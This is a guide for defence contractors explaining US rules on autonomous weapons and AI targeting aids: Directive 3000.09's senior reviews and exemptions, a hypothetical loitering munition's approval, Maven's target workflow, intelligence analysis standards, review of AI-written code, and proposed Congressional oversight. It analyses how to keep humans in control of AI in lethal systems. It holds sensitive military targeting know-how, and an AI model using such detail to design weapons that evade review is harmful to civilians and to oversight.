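1. Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, or will the department use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends an installation with people in it, or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft, by attacking equipment? The attack it meets must be time-critical or large enough to overwhelm the defences.
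3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels by attacking equipment?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a drone's electronics?

The second question applies to weapons such as the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against missiles and whose crew has very little time to choose targets. Kathleen Hicks, who signed the 2023 directive as Deputy Secretary of Defense, cited the Phalanx as a sign that the department had used such autonomy for decades, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

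The loitering munition does not qualify for the defensive exemptions when used to hunt launchers in enemy territory, even if an operator watches every flight. It would qualify if the Army used it only to hit incoming drones around a base, with an operator able to stop it. The same weapon can need senior review for one mission but not another, and commanders may not move it from one to the other without approval.

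An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's general rules on human judgment, testing, training and legal review. The department's acquisition guidance is also supposed to require a written record of why the exemption applies, once before formal development and again before fielding. Much of that record will consist of the contractor's technical description, so a brochure that oversells the weapon as having "full autonomy" can make the exemption harder to justify.

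An approved weapon that is later modified needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Because "substantially" is not defined, retraining a recognition model on pictures from a new region might or might not require new reviews. The program office should therefore describe in its first request the range of updates it expects.

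### Who decides, and when

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The directive sets no deadline for either decision.

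For the largest programs, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start full engineering work. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review at the end of the technology maturation phase. A company can therefore build early prototypes before the first autonomy review. Fielding means operational use, not tests, exercises or experiments. A prototype that troops use in operations counts as fielded whatever kind of agreement paid for it, so using an "other transaction" agreement does not avoid the review.

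The military department or agency, not the contractor, submits the request for approval to the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which sits under the under secretary for policy. An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the reviewing officials. Its members, who must be federal employees or serving members of the military, come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff. At a department's request, the group will advise on whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems a review might raise. Michael Horowitz, who directed the policy office in 2023, described the group to DefenseScoop as "essentially a clearing house". A contractor can ask the program office to consult the group early, when design changes cost less.

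### What each criterion asks of the contractor

The Department of Defense lists seven criteria for each review but does not say which documents a company must supply. The program office specifies those through the contract. The last column below lists the evidence each criterion would reasonably require.

| Subject | What the officials verify | Evidence from the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The design allows appropriate human judgment; by fielding, trained operators readily understand the controls and can see the system's status | Screen designs, a list of which actions belong to the operator and which to the weapon, trials with trained operators |
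| Time and area | The weapon completes engagements within the limits that commanders and operators intend, or else stops or seeks operator input | The way operators set limits, the software that enforces them, navigation errors, flight logs |
| Risk to non-targets | The targeting logic and the plan for using the weapon take account of this risk | Recognition errors by type of object and terrain, objects the weapon confuses, minimum distances from friendly troops |
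| Failures, including lost communications | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful; by fielding, the protections work and a monitoring regime is in place | Failure analysis, behaviour under jamming and false navigation signals, cybersecurity and anti-tamper tests |
| Testing | Plans exist before development; by fielding, realistic tests have assessed the weapon, and staff have shown that they can reprogram it quickly | Test plans and results, software version records, a timed correction of a known fault |
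| Training and doctrine | By fielding, operators and commanders have material that explains the weapon's capabilities and limits | Manuals, simulators, plain descriptions of known weaknesses, technical advice for the officers who write tactics |
| AI principles | Plans, and later actual use, match the department's ethical principles for AI | Records of training data, audit logs, a working means of disengagement |
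| Law | A preliminary legal review before development and a complete one before fielding | Descriptions of intended uses and effects, test data, engineers who can answer lawyers' questions |

A weapon must end the engagement or seek further input if it cannot stay within the commander's limits on time, area and other conditions. Losing the radio link does not trigger this rule by itself. A munition that can still determine its position and has time left may continue, but if it has also lost its position and cannot seek further input, it must stop. Losing the link matters more for an operator-supervised weapon, because nobody can then intervene.

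In 2023 the department added a sentence explaining that to "minimize" failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not achieving the lowest possible risk. The directive contains no figure for an acceptable level. It makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds, but a contractor needs its contract to specify the number for its own weapon.

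The legal review is a separate process. Wood and Hamilton explain that the department has reviewed new weapons under the law of war since 1974, and that Directive 5000.01 now requires it to do so. The lawyers ask whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully, the senior officials ask whether it satisfies the autonomy policy, and the testers establish what it can do. All three groups use much of the same evidence, so a contractor can save work by keeping one well-organised file for them all.

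The difficulty with this review process is speed, because a developer can sometimes produce the next version of a machine-learning model before testers have finished with the current one. If the review starts only when the weapon is ready, any fault it finds also affects the later versions already built on that model. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, which could consult them as they chose throughout development. This would probably catch some problems early. But an adviser who helped shape a design would be badly placed to judge it, so the reviewing officials would still need evidence from people outside the firm.

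### The loitering munition's two reviews

Suppose the Army first orders the semi-autonomous version of the munition. The program office records the exemption, and nobody asks for senior review.

In exercises, jamming cuts the video link before operators can mark a target. The Army asks for a second mode, in which the munition searches an area by itself and attacks any launcher of a specific enemy model. The munition now selects its own targets, so the entire weapon, including the old mode, needs senior review before formal development of the new version and again before fielding. This is required even though the airframe does not change and the new software is a small part of the system.

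For the first review, the contractor shows a planning screen on which the operator draws a search area and sets a twenty-minute time limit. The software checks the munition's position throughout the flight. If time runs out, or if false satellite signals make the position doubtful, the munition breaks off and flies into empty ground that the operator chose before launch. If only the video link fails, it continues, because the new mode is meant for that situation.

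The officials also ask what else looks like a launcher from above. In early data, the software sometimes confuses launchers with fire engines and long timber lorries. A nearby ally operates the same model of launcher. The contractor proposes a higher confidence threshold, and the Army limits the concept of employment to open country with no friendly units in the search area. With the test plan and preliminary legal review complete, all three officials approve development.

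The second review depends on test results for both the operators and the system. Several trained operators thought that a button labelled "search" would only make the munition look for launchers, when it also authorised the strike. The contractor changes the label, adds a warning that the munition will attack without further approval, and repeats the trial with different operators. Engineers stop the software confusing timber lorries with launchers and retest it against decoys and jamming. The Army finishes the tactics and the training course, using the contractor's description of the remaining weaknesses, and the lawyers complete their review. The officials can now approve fielding for the missions in the request.

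A year later the Army wants to use the munition in towns, against pickup trucks carrying guns. The environment and targets are very different, so the weapon goes back to the first review. The contractor could instead offer a version that sends the operator a picture of each truck and waits for the operator to select it. That version would be semi-autonomous and need no senior review if it had no autonomous mode, but it would be of little use when the enemy jammed the link.

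### The waiver for urgent military need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the three under secretaries involved, or the Vice Chairman, can request the waiver. A contractor can't request one, but it can tell the program office how soon it could deliver.

Human Rights Watch calls the waiver a loophole. It could be a large one, because the directive neither defines urgent need nor limits how long a waiver lasts, and in wartime officials could describe most new weapons as urgent. But the waiver removes only the step at which three senior officials must review the evidence against the approval criteria and can refuse. The directive's separate rules on design, testing, training and legal review still apply, and so does the contract. Congress now gets notice of each waiver, but only after the department has granted it.

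### The dispute over "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The department has never given "appropriate" a fixed meaning in its central standard. According to Tan, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate. The argument for flexibility has some merit, because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while an officer looking for launchers near a village may have half an hour. If every shot needed approval, the ship's gun would be useless, but a rule loose enough for the gun would require too little oversight from the officer.

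Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 text, stressed that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. In June 2026 he told NOTUS that his team had written it to adapt to new technology. He trusted the military to want reliable weapons, so he was not very worried about the coming update, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to codify the human role in decisions on force.

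Human Rights Watch says neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of human judgment is or who decides it. The group and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic want to ban weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", and all autonomous weapons that target people. The directive bans neither. It exempts some weapons that attack equipment from senior review and allows weapons that target people if senior officials approve them.

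The 2023 revision also removed several references to "control". An unnamed official told campaigners that the change was for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers the physical act of stopping a weapon as well as the decision. The group also noticed that the old text aimed to "ensure" that systems were robust, while the new one calls for "sufficient confidence". Contractors will find the new standard easier to meet, since no test can ensure that a weapon will never fail.

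The new definition of "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The group's fear that the definition covers only attacks on the wrong target, and leaves out unintended damage to other things, is therefore a weaker objection.

Critics are partly right that the standard is empty, because its wording alone doesn't tell an engineer what to build. The surrounding rules are more specific. They require limits on time and area, a way to deactivate the system, and a screen that operators understand. They also specify who decides, at least for weapons that need senior review. But the directive sets no minimum level of human involvement. If the three officials considered it appropriate for a weapon to attack people with nobody watching, the directive would not stop them, though the law of war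 might.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it provides a way to approve weapons that work without one. A department official added to the confusion by telling NOTUS that the department makes sure "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. A contractor should design to the written standard and ask the program office whether it wants more.

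Analysts have concentrated on the directive's definitions. Tan proposes that the department explain how narrowly a target group must be defined, and where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps fit in the definitions. CSIS goes further and proposes bringing targeting software under the directive. It argues that this follows the directive's own test, which concerns the human role rather than the physical object.

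Tan's clarification would be easier to apply because it settles real cases without changing which products need review. The CSIS definition would close a serious gap, but it could subject command software that changes every few weeks to a process designed for missiles. Neither would establish how much human judgment is enough.

### Friendly fire and Senator Gallego's questions

A week after President Trump ordered the update, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, warned Hegseth in a letter of 12 June that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). Allies might then close their bases or airspace to US forces, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident.

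Gallego put six numbered questions to Hegseth:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, or as a result of AI targeting recommendations?
2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use autonomous weapons incidents to undermine US access to allied territory?
3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm?
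4. What safeguards protect civilians in host countries?
5. Have allies received briefings on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often?
6. Which staff deal with civilian harm from these systems, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which leads much of the department's drone work, have any of its own?

Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, and the following week he told NOTUS that Hegseth's office had not replied. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* also covered the letter but included no response from the department.

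The 2023 text of the directive addresses some of Gallego's questions. Reviewers must consider risks to non-targets, which include friendly troops, and the definition of failure includes spoofing, decoys and enemy cyberattacks. The directive does not require briefings for allies, assign staff to work on civilian harm, or cover targeting recommendations from software that is not part of a weapon system. Even a complete answer about the directive would therefore have left several of the questions unanswered.

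Human judgment alone does not prevent friendly fire. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers with powerful scopes and a machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, and its shots wounded two Rangers.

Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes giving the decision to a machine in close ground combat, where a figure at a window could be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where fewer things could confuse them. The incident supports the idea that the right amount of human judgment depends on the setting, and it gives contractors a practical reason to display conflicting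 evidence alongside confirming evidence. It cannot show that people judge better than machines, because it is a single case and a person made the mistake.

### How little is public about completed reviews

No public record shows which weapons have passed or failed senior review. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a department spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed such a review. This may be because the department was developing few autonomous weapons, or because program offices kept their designs within the exempt classes.

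Officials have since said less. In August 2023, a senior official told DefenseScoop that the process under the new text had started, but that the details were "not unclassified". The next month, a spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon and gave no reason. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

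Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could use a list of a weapon's failures. The department seems to have less reason to withhold the number of reviews, their average length or the most common reasons for refusal. Human Rights Watch wants the reviews to be transparent, with clarity about who decides when a weapon needs one.

The secrecy also favours companies whose weapons have been through both reviews, because they know what the officials asked and how long the reviews took. A new bidder has to estimate the work from fourteen general criteria. Its best substitute for that experience is to have the program office take an early design to the working group.

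## Meeting the rules for targeting aids, intelligence analysis and software agents

A weapon that has passed senior review can still hit the wrong building if software proposed the wrong target. Directive 3000.09 may not cover that software, but the law of war, joint targeting doctrine, the intelligence community's standards for analysis and the Defense Department's software rules still bear on it. Officials wrote most of these for human staff, so a contractor has to work out what each one means for its product.

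### How Maven turns sensor data into a proposed target

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the department's best-known targeting aid. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to search drone video with software. Every combatant command now uses the system's digital map, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In a memo Bloomberg saw in March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg described plans to make Maven a program of record, which would give it stable funding.

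In outline, the process runs like this:

1. The system gathers drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports.
2. Recognition models mark objects that resemble ones they have learned, such as rocket launchers, and attach a location and a score.
3. The software puts these detections on the map and links those that seem to come from the same object.
4. An analyst compares a detection with the original image and, if satisfied, nominates the object as a target. Staff then follow it from stage to stage on a screen called the Target Workbench.
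5. Targeting staff add the object's function, exact coordinates and an estimate of civilian harm, and lawyers review the file.
6. The software suggests which aircraft, ship or gun could attack, and with which munition.
7. A commander with authority over the strike approves or refuses it.

People decide at the fourth, fifth and seventh steps, but the software has already narrowed what they see. An analyst can reject a false detection fairly easily, but is much less likely to notice an ambulance that the models never marked.

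Maven saves a great deal of labour. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares a 20-person team using Maven with a group of about 2,000 people in 2003. If the two groups produced similar numbers of targets, each person using Maven produces as many as a hundred people did in 2003. This staffing comparison does not show that the smaller team checks each target as carefully.

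CSET also wants the department to copy the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army formation where operators and software engineers develop these tools together. This should get useful features into service quickly. But an engineer might remove a confirmation step because one user finds it annoying and asks for the change, even though the contract requires the step. The contractor needs someone to check users' requests against the contract before anyone acts on them.

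The US campaign in Iran, Operation Epic Fury, has tested these tools on a large scale. The Pentagon has reportedly used AI there to generate hundreds of target recommendations, locate and rank the targets, and evaluate whether attacking them would be legal, according to the Brennan Center. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment has remained central to targeting in the campaign. But a strike on an elementary school in Minab, which reportedly killed about 120 children, has put Maven under scrutiny. The fact that the strike happened while these tools were in use does not show that software proposed the school as a target or that a reviewer ignored a warning. If the contractor built a log of what the system displayed and who approved the target, investigators could use it to answer both questions.

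### What the person who approves has to check

CNN reported that Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". It also reported that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions and their consequences, but does not explicitly limit where the military may use AI in the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it.

Human oversight of targeting aids therefore rests mainly on commanders' ordinary duties to distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm. Commanders cannot meet any of these duties by relying on a recognition model's high score alone, because a correctly identified army truck may be parked outside a hospital.

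Joint targeting doctrine sets out procedures for carrying out the duties. Commanders must follow it unless exceptional circumstances require otherwise. The latest public edition, from 2018, describes a six-phase cycle that starts with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the attack. It includes two checks on a proposed target. In vetting, intelligence staff assess whether the information behind the target is accurate. In validation, targeting staff assess whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

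*Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reported that the Joint Chiefs' manual on target development, since replaced, warned in bold type that a lack of "due diligence" could damage US and allied strategy. For a supplier, due diligence means providing separate evidence for vetting and validation, rather than a single "target quality" score, which would help with neither. Vetting depends on where the information came from and how old it is, and validation depends on who uses the target building and what stands next to it.

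How many people check a target also depends on the kind of strike. US Africa Command divides air strikes into deliberate and defensive strikes, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Deliberate strikes go through several layers of vetting, and military lawyers review the intelligence. Under President Biden, the high-level vetting ran through the Joint Staff and the executive branch. President Trump has since eased the rules and widened the range of people commanders may target. A supplier therefore cannot assume that a senior official in Washington will catch a bad recommendation.

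### The unpublished revision of April 2026

The department has not released the targeting doctrine it approved in April 2026, so the public knows it only through Bloomberg's report of 25 June. Under existing procedures, a human operator starts each action. According to Amoussou's summary of the report, the new doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts some steps under human supervision. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes the key phrase as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". By the same account, the revision is meant to speed up operations and includes a warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", but no ethical guidelines.

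The quoted phrases do not establish Wondrasek's conclusion that commanders will now supervise strikes that AI initiates and may have only seconds to veto them. "Actions" could include pointing a second camera at a suspected launcher or assembling a target file, and software could start either without deciding on an attack. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, but the official was describing tools already in use, and the doctrine will also guide later ones.

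Until the text is public, a contractor should ask the program office which steps the software may start by itself. The sensible design is to give the software a list of permitted steps, let only an authorised person change the list, and record every change.

The answer matters most for AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal without asking a person at each one. As Tan pointed out, Directive 3000.09 does not clearly cover them. One agent-based tool is meant to offer commanders new target options within seconds (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). Critics at a Washington hearing on 16 September warned that targeting at such speeds may be too fast for people to authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A House bill would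 extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*).

### What the intelligence community's rules ask of a product

Much of the information in a target file comes from intelligence agencies, which have their own standards. Most of the published standards predate current AI and apply to the analyst or the agency. The last column shows what a supplier would reasonably build to help analysts and agencies comply.

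| Rule | What it asks of the agency's staff | What the product needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Community Directive 203, analytic standards (2015) | Describe the quality of sources, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives | Separate fields for evidence and inference; a way to record competing explanations |
| Intelligence Community Directive 206, sourcing (2015) | Cite the sources behind the analysis in finished reports | A link from each statement to the original report, with its date and a description of the source |
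| Principles of AI ethics (2020) | Apply human judgment, especially where rights are at stake, and identify who is accountable | A named reviewer, and a means of overruling the output |
| AI ethics framework (2020) | Work through questions on purpose, human involvement, testing, versions and periodic review | Plain documentation of limits; a version history |
| Executive Order 12333 and the procedures under it | Collect, keep and share information about Americans only within set limits | Search controls, deletion dates, masking of names |

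The analytic standards distinguish likelihood from confidence, but many AI products do not. Likelihood is the chance that something is true, and Directive 203 gives set phrases for it, such as "likely" for 55 to 80 per cent. Confidence concerns how good the evidence is. An analyst can think an attack likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it depends on one informant. Showing "90% confidence" on a screen confuses the two, and the figure may be a raw model score that measures neither. The supplier should state what the score measures and leave the analyst to write both judgments.

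Source links need similar care, because a language model can attach a real report to a sentence that the report does not support, and a busy reader may take the link as proof. The software can help by showing the exact passage beside the sentence and marking any sentence without a source. It should also detect when three reports all derive from one intercepted call, so that readers don't mistake a single source for three.

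Finished reports normally go through a reviewer before release, and a product can support this by blocking publication until a named person signs the draft. Software that works earlier in the process is harder to fit into the rules. The hypothetical NSA program from an earlier section only ranks intercepted messages, so it produces no report for a reviewer to sign. The ethics principles still apply, but the detailed standards on sourcing and uncertainty apply only when an analyst writes something. A supplier can narrow that gap by recording why the program ranked a message low and by giving reviewers a random sample of low-ranked messages.

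Defence intelligence agencies handle information about Americans under Manual 5240.01, which the Attorney General approved. Staff must tailor their searches of unevaluated material to return as little information about Americans as practicable. The agencies also need written procedures for documenting the basis of a search meant to reveal such information. The product can require users to enter the reason before it runs the search. Deleting a record to meet a retention limit does not remove what a model learned from it in training, so the supplier should keep such records out of the training data or be ready to retrain the model.

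The intelligence community also has a directive on AI, number 505, issued at the end of the Biden administration. President Trump has since rescinded NSM-25, so a bidder should ask whether the agency still applies the directive. Other rules are secret, including the classified annex that the president ordered in NSPM-11 and many agencies' internal procedures. A prime contractor with the right clearances may be able to read them, but its uncleared subcontractor has to build to a requirement without seeing the rule behind it.

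### Who reviews the code that AI writes

AI may also have written part of the software in a targeting or intelligence product. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in effect since 8 September, sets rules for AI-written code. It covers nearly all the department's software, including national security systems, but does not replace the Director of National Intelligence's rules on protecting intelligence systems.

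Developers and their teams stay fully accountable for code that they generate or modify with AI. A person must review and approve every AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. All AI-generated code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write. Before the code joins a codebase, the review must cover:

- security vulnerabilities and whether the security controls work properly
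- safety implications
- logical errors and subtle bugs
- possible infringement of intellectual property, and licence obligations.

The instruction does not require the reviewer to be independent, so the developer who prompted the AI could apparently also approve the result. Human approval is mandatory only for critical functions. For less important changes, another AI system might do much of the review if the program already reviews human-written code that way. A contractor working on a targeting aid would be wise to treat everything that affects detection, ranking or approval as safety-critical and have a second engineer review it.

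Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes the accountability rule to mean that staff could be "on the hook" if things go badly. However, the instruction binds the department's own organisations, so a contractor's liability still depends on its contract.

Some other requirements could disrupt a company's normal work. Developers may not enter non-public department code into a generative AI service unless the service is approved and runs on the department's information systems. The service's supplier must guarantee by contract that government data and prompts will not be used to train any outside model, and must allow audits. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software.

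Basic research, technology development and prototypes are exempt until the software moves into acquisition or operational use. A contractor that hopes to sell its prototype should still keep the record from the start, because it may be impossible to work out two years later which model wrote which function. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, guidance for defence software teams, gives a similar warning about data security. If a team writes code in a low-security environment but will deploy it in a stricter one, the stricter rules apply from the beginning.

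At the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren Division, developers have the final say on every AI recommendation and reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before production, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. The figure, from the division's own software lead, suggests that developers there do read the code, but it does not measure how many faults remain in the code they accept.

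The instruction is less helpful on agents in operation. For each AI-enabled capability, the department's organisations must assess the risks, set measurable benchmarks, check them before deployment and monitor them afterwards. But the human approval requirement concerns changes to code, such as when an engineer uses AI to rewrite the function that ranks targets. The instruction does not require anyone to approve the new order if an agent reorders the targets during a mission.

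An agent may also write and run a short script during a task. The review rule covers "scripts", so read literally, it requires someone to review this one before it runs, although the drafters were probably thinking of software development. The contractor can avoid the problem by limiting the agent to tools that people have already reviewed, though this makes the agent less flexible.

### What the classification pilot leaves to people

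In a memo of 5 October 2026, Feinberg ordered a small pilot of AI for deciding how secret the department's information is. The pilot is due to start within six months and will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), developed by the Air Force. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that if it succeeds, ACME would become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions.

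An original classification decision is the first finding that information needs protection. Under Executive Order 13526, only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority can make one, and they must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Staff who later use the information in new documents carry over its marking, and the order requires that they, like the original classifiers, be identifiable.

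The memo's phrase could therefore mean that ACME is a reference work, which stores officials' decisions and applies them to new documents. It could also mean that ACME makes the original decisions, in which case the department would need a change to the executive order or an official who adopts each result. There is no public account of how the pilot divides the work, including whether a person must confirm each marking or only a sample. A supplier can most safely assume that an official must still make the original decision, describe the damage and sign.

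The case for automation is fairly strong. In an August notice to industry, officials described a system in which hundreds of people have original classification authority, tools are outdated, error rates are high, over-classification is frequent, and the paper backlog is about 140 million pages. That backlog is too large for any realistic number of reviewers to read closely.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that automation could reduce misclassification but might also spread mistakes faster. Wallin also pointed out that an adversary can combine several harmless releases to infer a secret. A reviewer who sees one document at a time cannot catch this, so the software would have to show what the department has already released on the subject.

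### One target nomination from start to finish

An earlier section described a hypothetical Air Force tool that proposes targets from drone video and intercepted radio signals. The table below covers the case where officials have decided that the tool is not a weapon. Job titles will vary between units, and each duty in the last column binds the contractor only if the contract includes it.

| Decision | Responsible person | What that person sees | Contractor's duty |
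|---|---|---|---|
| Where to search, and for what | Mission commander | Search area, object types, known error rates | Enforce the limits; state which objects the models confuse |
| Is the detection real? | Imagery analyst | The original frame, its age, the location error, other possible identifications | Link every detection to the raw video |
| Do the signal and the vehicle belong together? | Intelligence analyst | Each source separately, and the software's reason for linking them | Let the analyst break the link; flag conflicting evidence |
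| Nominate the target? | Targeting officer | The full file, including evidence against the nomination | Require a written reason; record the name and time |
| Is the target valid? | Validating officer, with a lawyer's advice | Expected civilian harm, protected sites nearby, rules of engagement | Supply current data; never label a target "lawful" automatically |
| Approve the attack? | Commander with strike authority | The live picture, and everything that has changed since validation | Block the order until the commander approves |
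| Call it off? | The same commander or the weapon's operator | Live video, time left, state of the radio link | Send the cancellation at once and show whether it arrived |

Wondrasek reports a proposal to keep the analyst who finds a target separate from the commander who authorises the attack. The table separates these roles, and the software should enforce the separation by preventing one account from approving both steps.

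At 9.10 the system intercepts a call from a phone that belongs to an enemy commander. At 9.25 a drone films a pickup truck nearby, and the software proposes the truck as a target with a score of 0.91. The imagery analyst confirms that it is a pickup truck, but the score measures only how closely the object resembles a pickup, not how likely the commander is to be inside. The phone's position is accurate to 300 metres, and there are three similar trucks within that distance. The screen shows that distance as a circle around the phone's position, so the intelligence analyst sees the problem and removes the link between the phone and the truck.

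Twenty minutes later the commander uses the phone again, and the drone films a man making a call beside one of the trucks. The analyst restores the link, noting that the identification depends on a single source because both calls came from the same phone. The targeting officer nominates the truck, and the validating officer approves it on condition that the road stays empty.

A bus then breaks down beside the truck. The officer's validation was correct when given, but the situation has changed, so a screen showing only a green "validated" mark would mislead the strike commander. The contractor's software compares the live picture with the conditions of the validation, withdraws the mark and sends the file back, and the commander waits.

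After the mission, the unit asks for the software to check the phone's location error before it proposes a link. An engineer has an AI system write the new code. Because the code affects which people the software proposes for attack, the contractor treats it as safety-critical and has a second engineer review and approve it. During the review, the second engineer notices that the AI has read the error in feet instead of metres, which would have shrunk the circle to less than a third of its proper width and left only one truck inside.

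## What Congress has required and proposed

Congress has left most of the rules on human oversight to the president and the Defense Department. Current statutes require the department to tell Congress about certain autonomous weapons, but do not require anyone to supervise them. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed going much further in its bill for the fiscal 2027 defence act. Negotiators released a compromise text on 8 December, which was not yet law on 9 December.

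### The duties in force

Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 defence act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The report goes to the armed services committees and defence appropriators of both chambers, so their members should learn which weapons have passed senior review, even though the public does not. The requirement does not cover semi-autonomous weapons or non-lethal ones, such as autonomous jammers.

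A manufacturer does not report to Congress under this section, but the program office will probably use the manufacturer's technical descriptions. The company should mark its trade secrets before handing over any material, because it cannot control who reads the report.

Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the 30-day notice of waivers under Directive 3000.09. For a contractor, the most useful item in the notice is the estimate of how long the waiver will last. A contractor delivering under a waiver should ask for that estimate and keep collecting evidence for the senior review that the weapon will presumably need when the waiver ends. The contract should specify who pays for that work.

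Section 1061 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act is easy to miss because it is in Title X, outside the AI subtitle in Title XV. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes that subtitle and notes that other titles contain related provisions.

A weapon can still enter service without appearing in either disclosure. If a program office classifies it as semi-autonomous or places it in an exempt class, there is no senior approval or waiver to report. Congress would hear about the hypothetical loitering munition once it could search for launchers by itself, but not about the first version, in which the operator marked each vehicle.

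An older provision, in the fiscal 2024 act, requires the department to notify Congress of changes to the directive. If the department has already issued its overdue update in restricted form, the defence committees should know about it even if bidders do not.

### The Senate committee's framework

The committee's bill would keep the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" (quoted by the Arms Control Association). O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had sought language on human responsibility. The main provisions are sections 1647 and 1653 in the text on Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

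The committee also listed what a system must have or allow. A supplier would have to meet these requirements only once they were in its contract. The second and third columns below show what a program office could reasonably ask for.

| Item in the committee's framework | Product feature | Deliverable |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | A live display of the weapon's mode, its target and the time left | Trials showing how many weapons one trained operator can follow |
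| A means to intervene or terminate | A cancel command, with confirmation that the weapon received it | Measured delay between command and effect, with and without jamming |
| Fail-safes that enable manual control | Handover to the operator after a fault | A list of faults and the weapon's response to each |
| Adequate monitoring data | Position, link quality, sensor faults and recognition scores | A data format that the government can read without the supplier's software |
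| Records of target-selection data and logic | Stored images, scores, thresholds, operator's limits and software version | A log, and a tool for replaying a decision |
| Compliance with law, rules of engagement and policy | Adjustable limits on area, time and type of target | Technical answers for the legal reviewers |
| An incident repository | Automatic flags for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Incident reports in an agreed form, by an agreed deadline |
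| No AI decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | No software route from a recommendation to a launch order | A system diagram, and tests showing that only a person can complete the order |

The fail-safe would be the hardest requirement for the loitering munition to meet. Its search mode is for when jamming cuts the radio link, and an operator cannot take manual control without that link. The contractor could have the munition abort whenever it loses the link, but that would defeat the purpose of the search mode. If the framework becomes law, the department will have to decide whether an automatic abort on other grounds, such as an expired time limit or an uncertain position, is enough.

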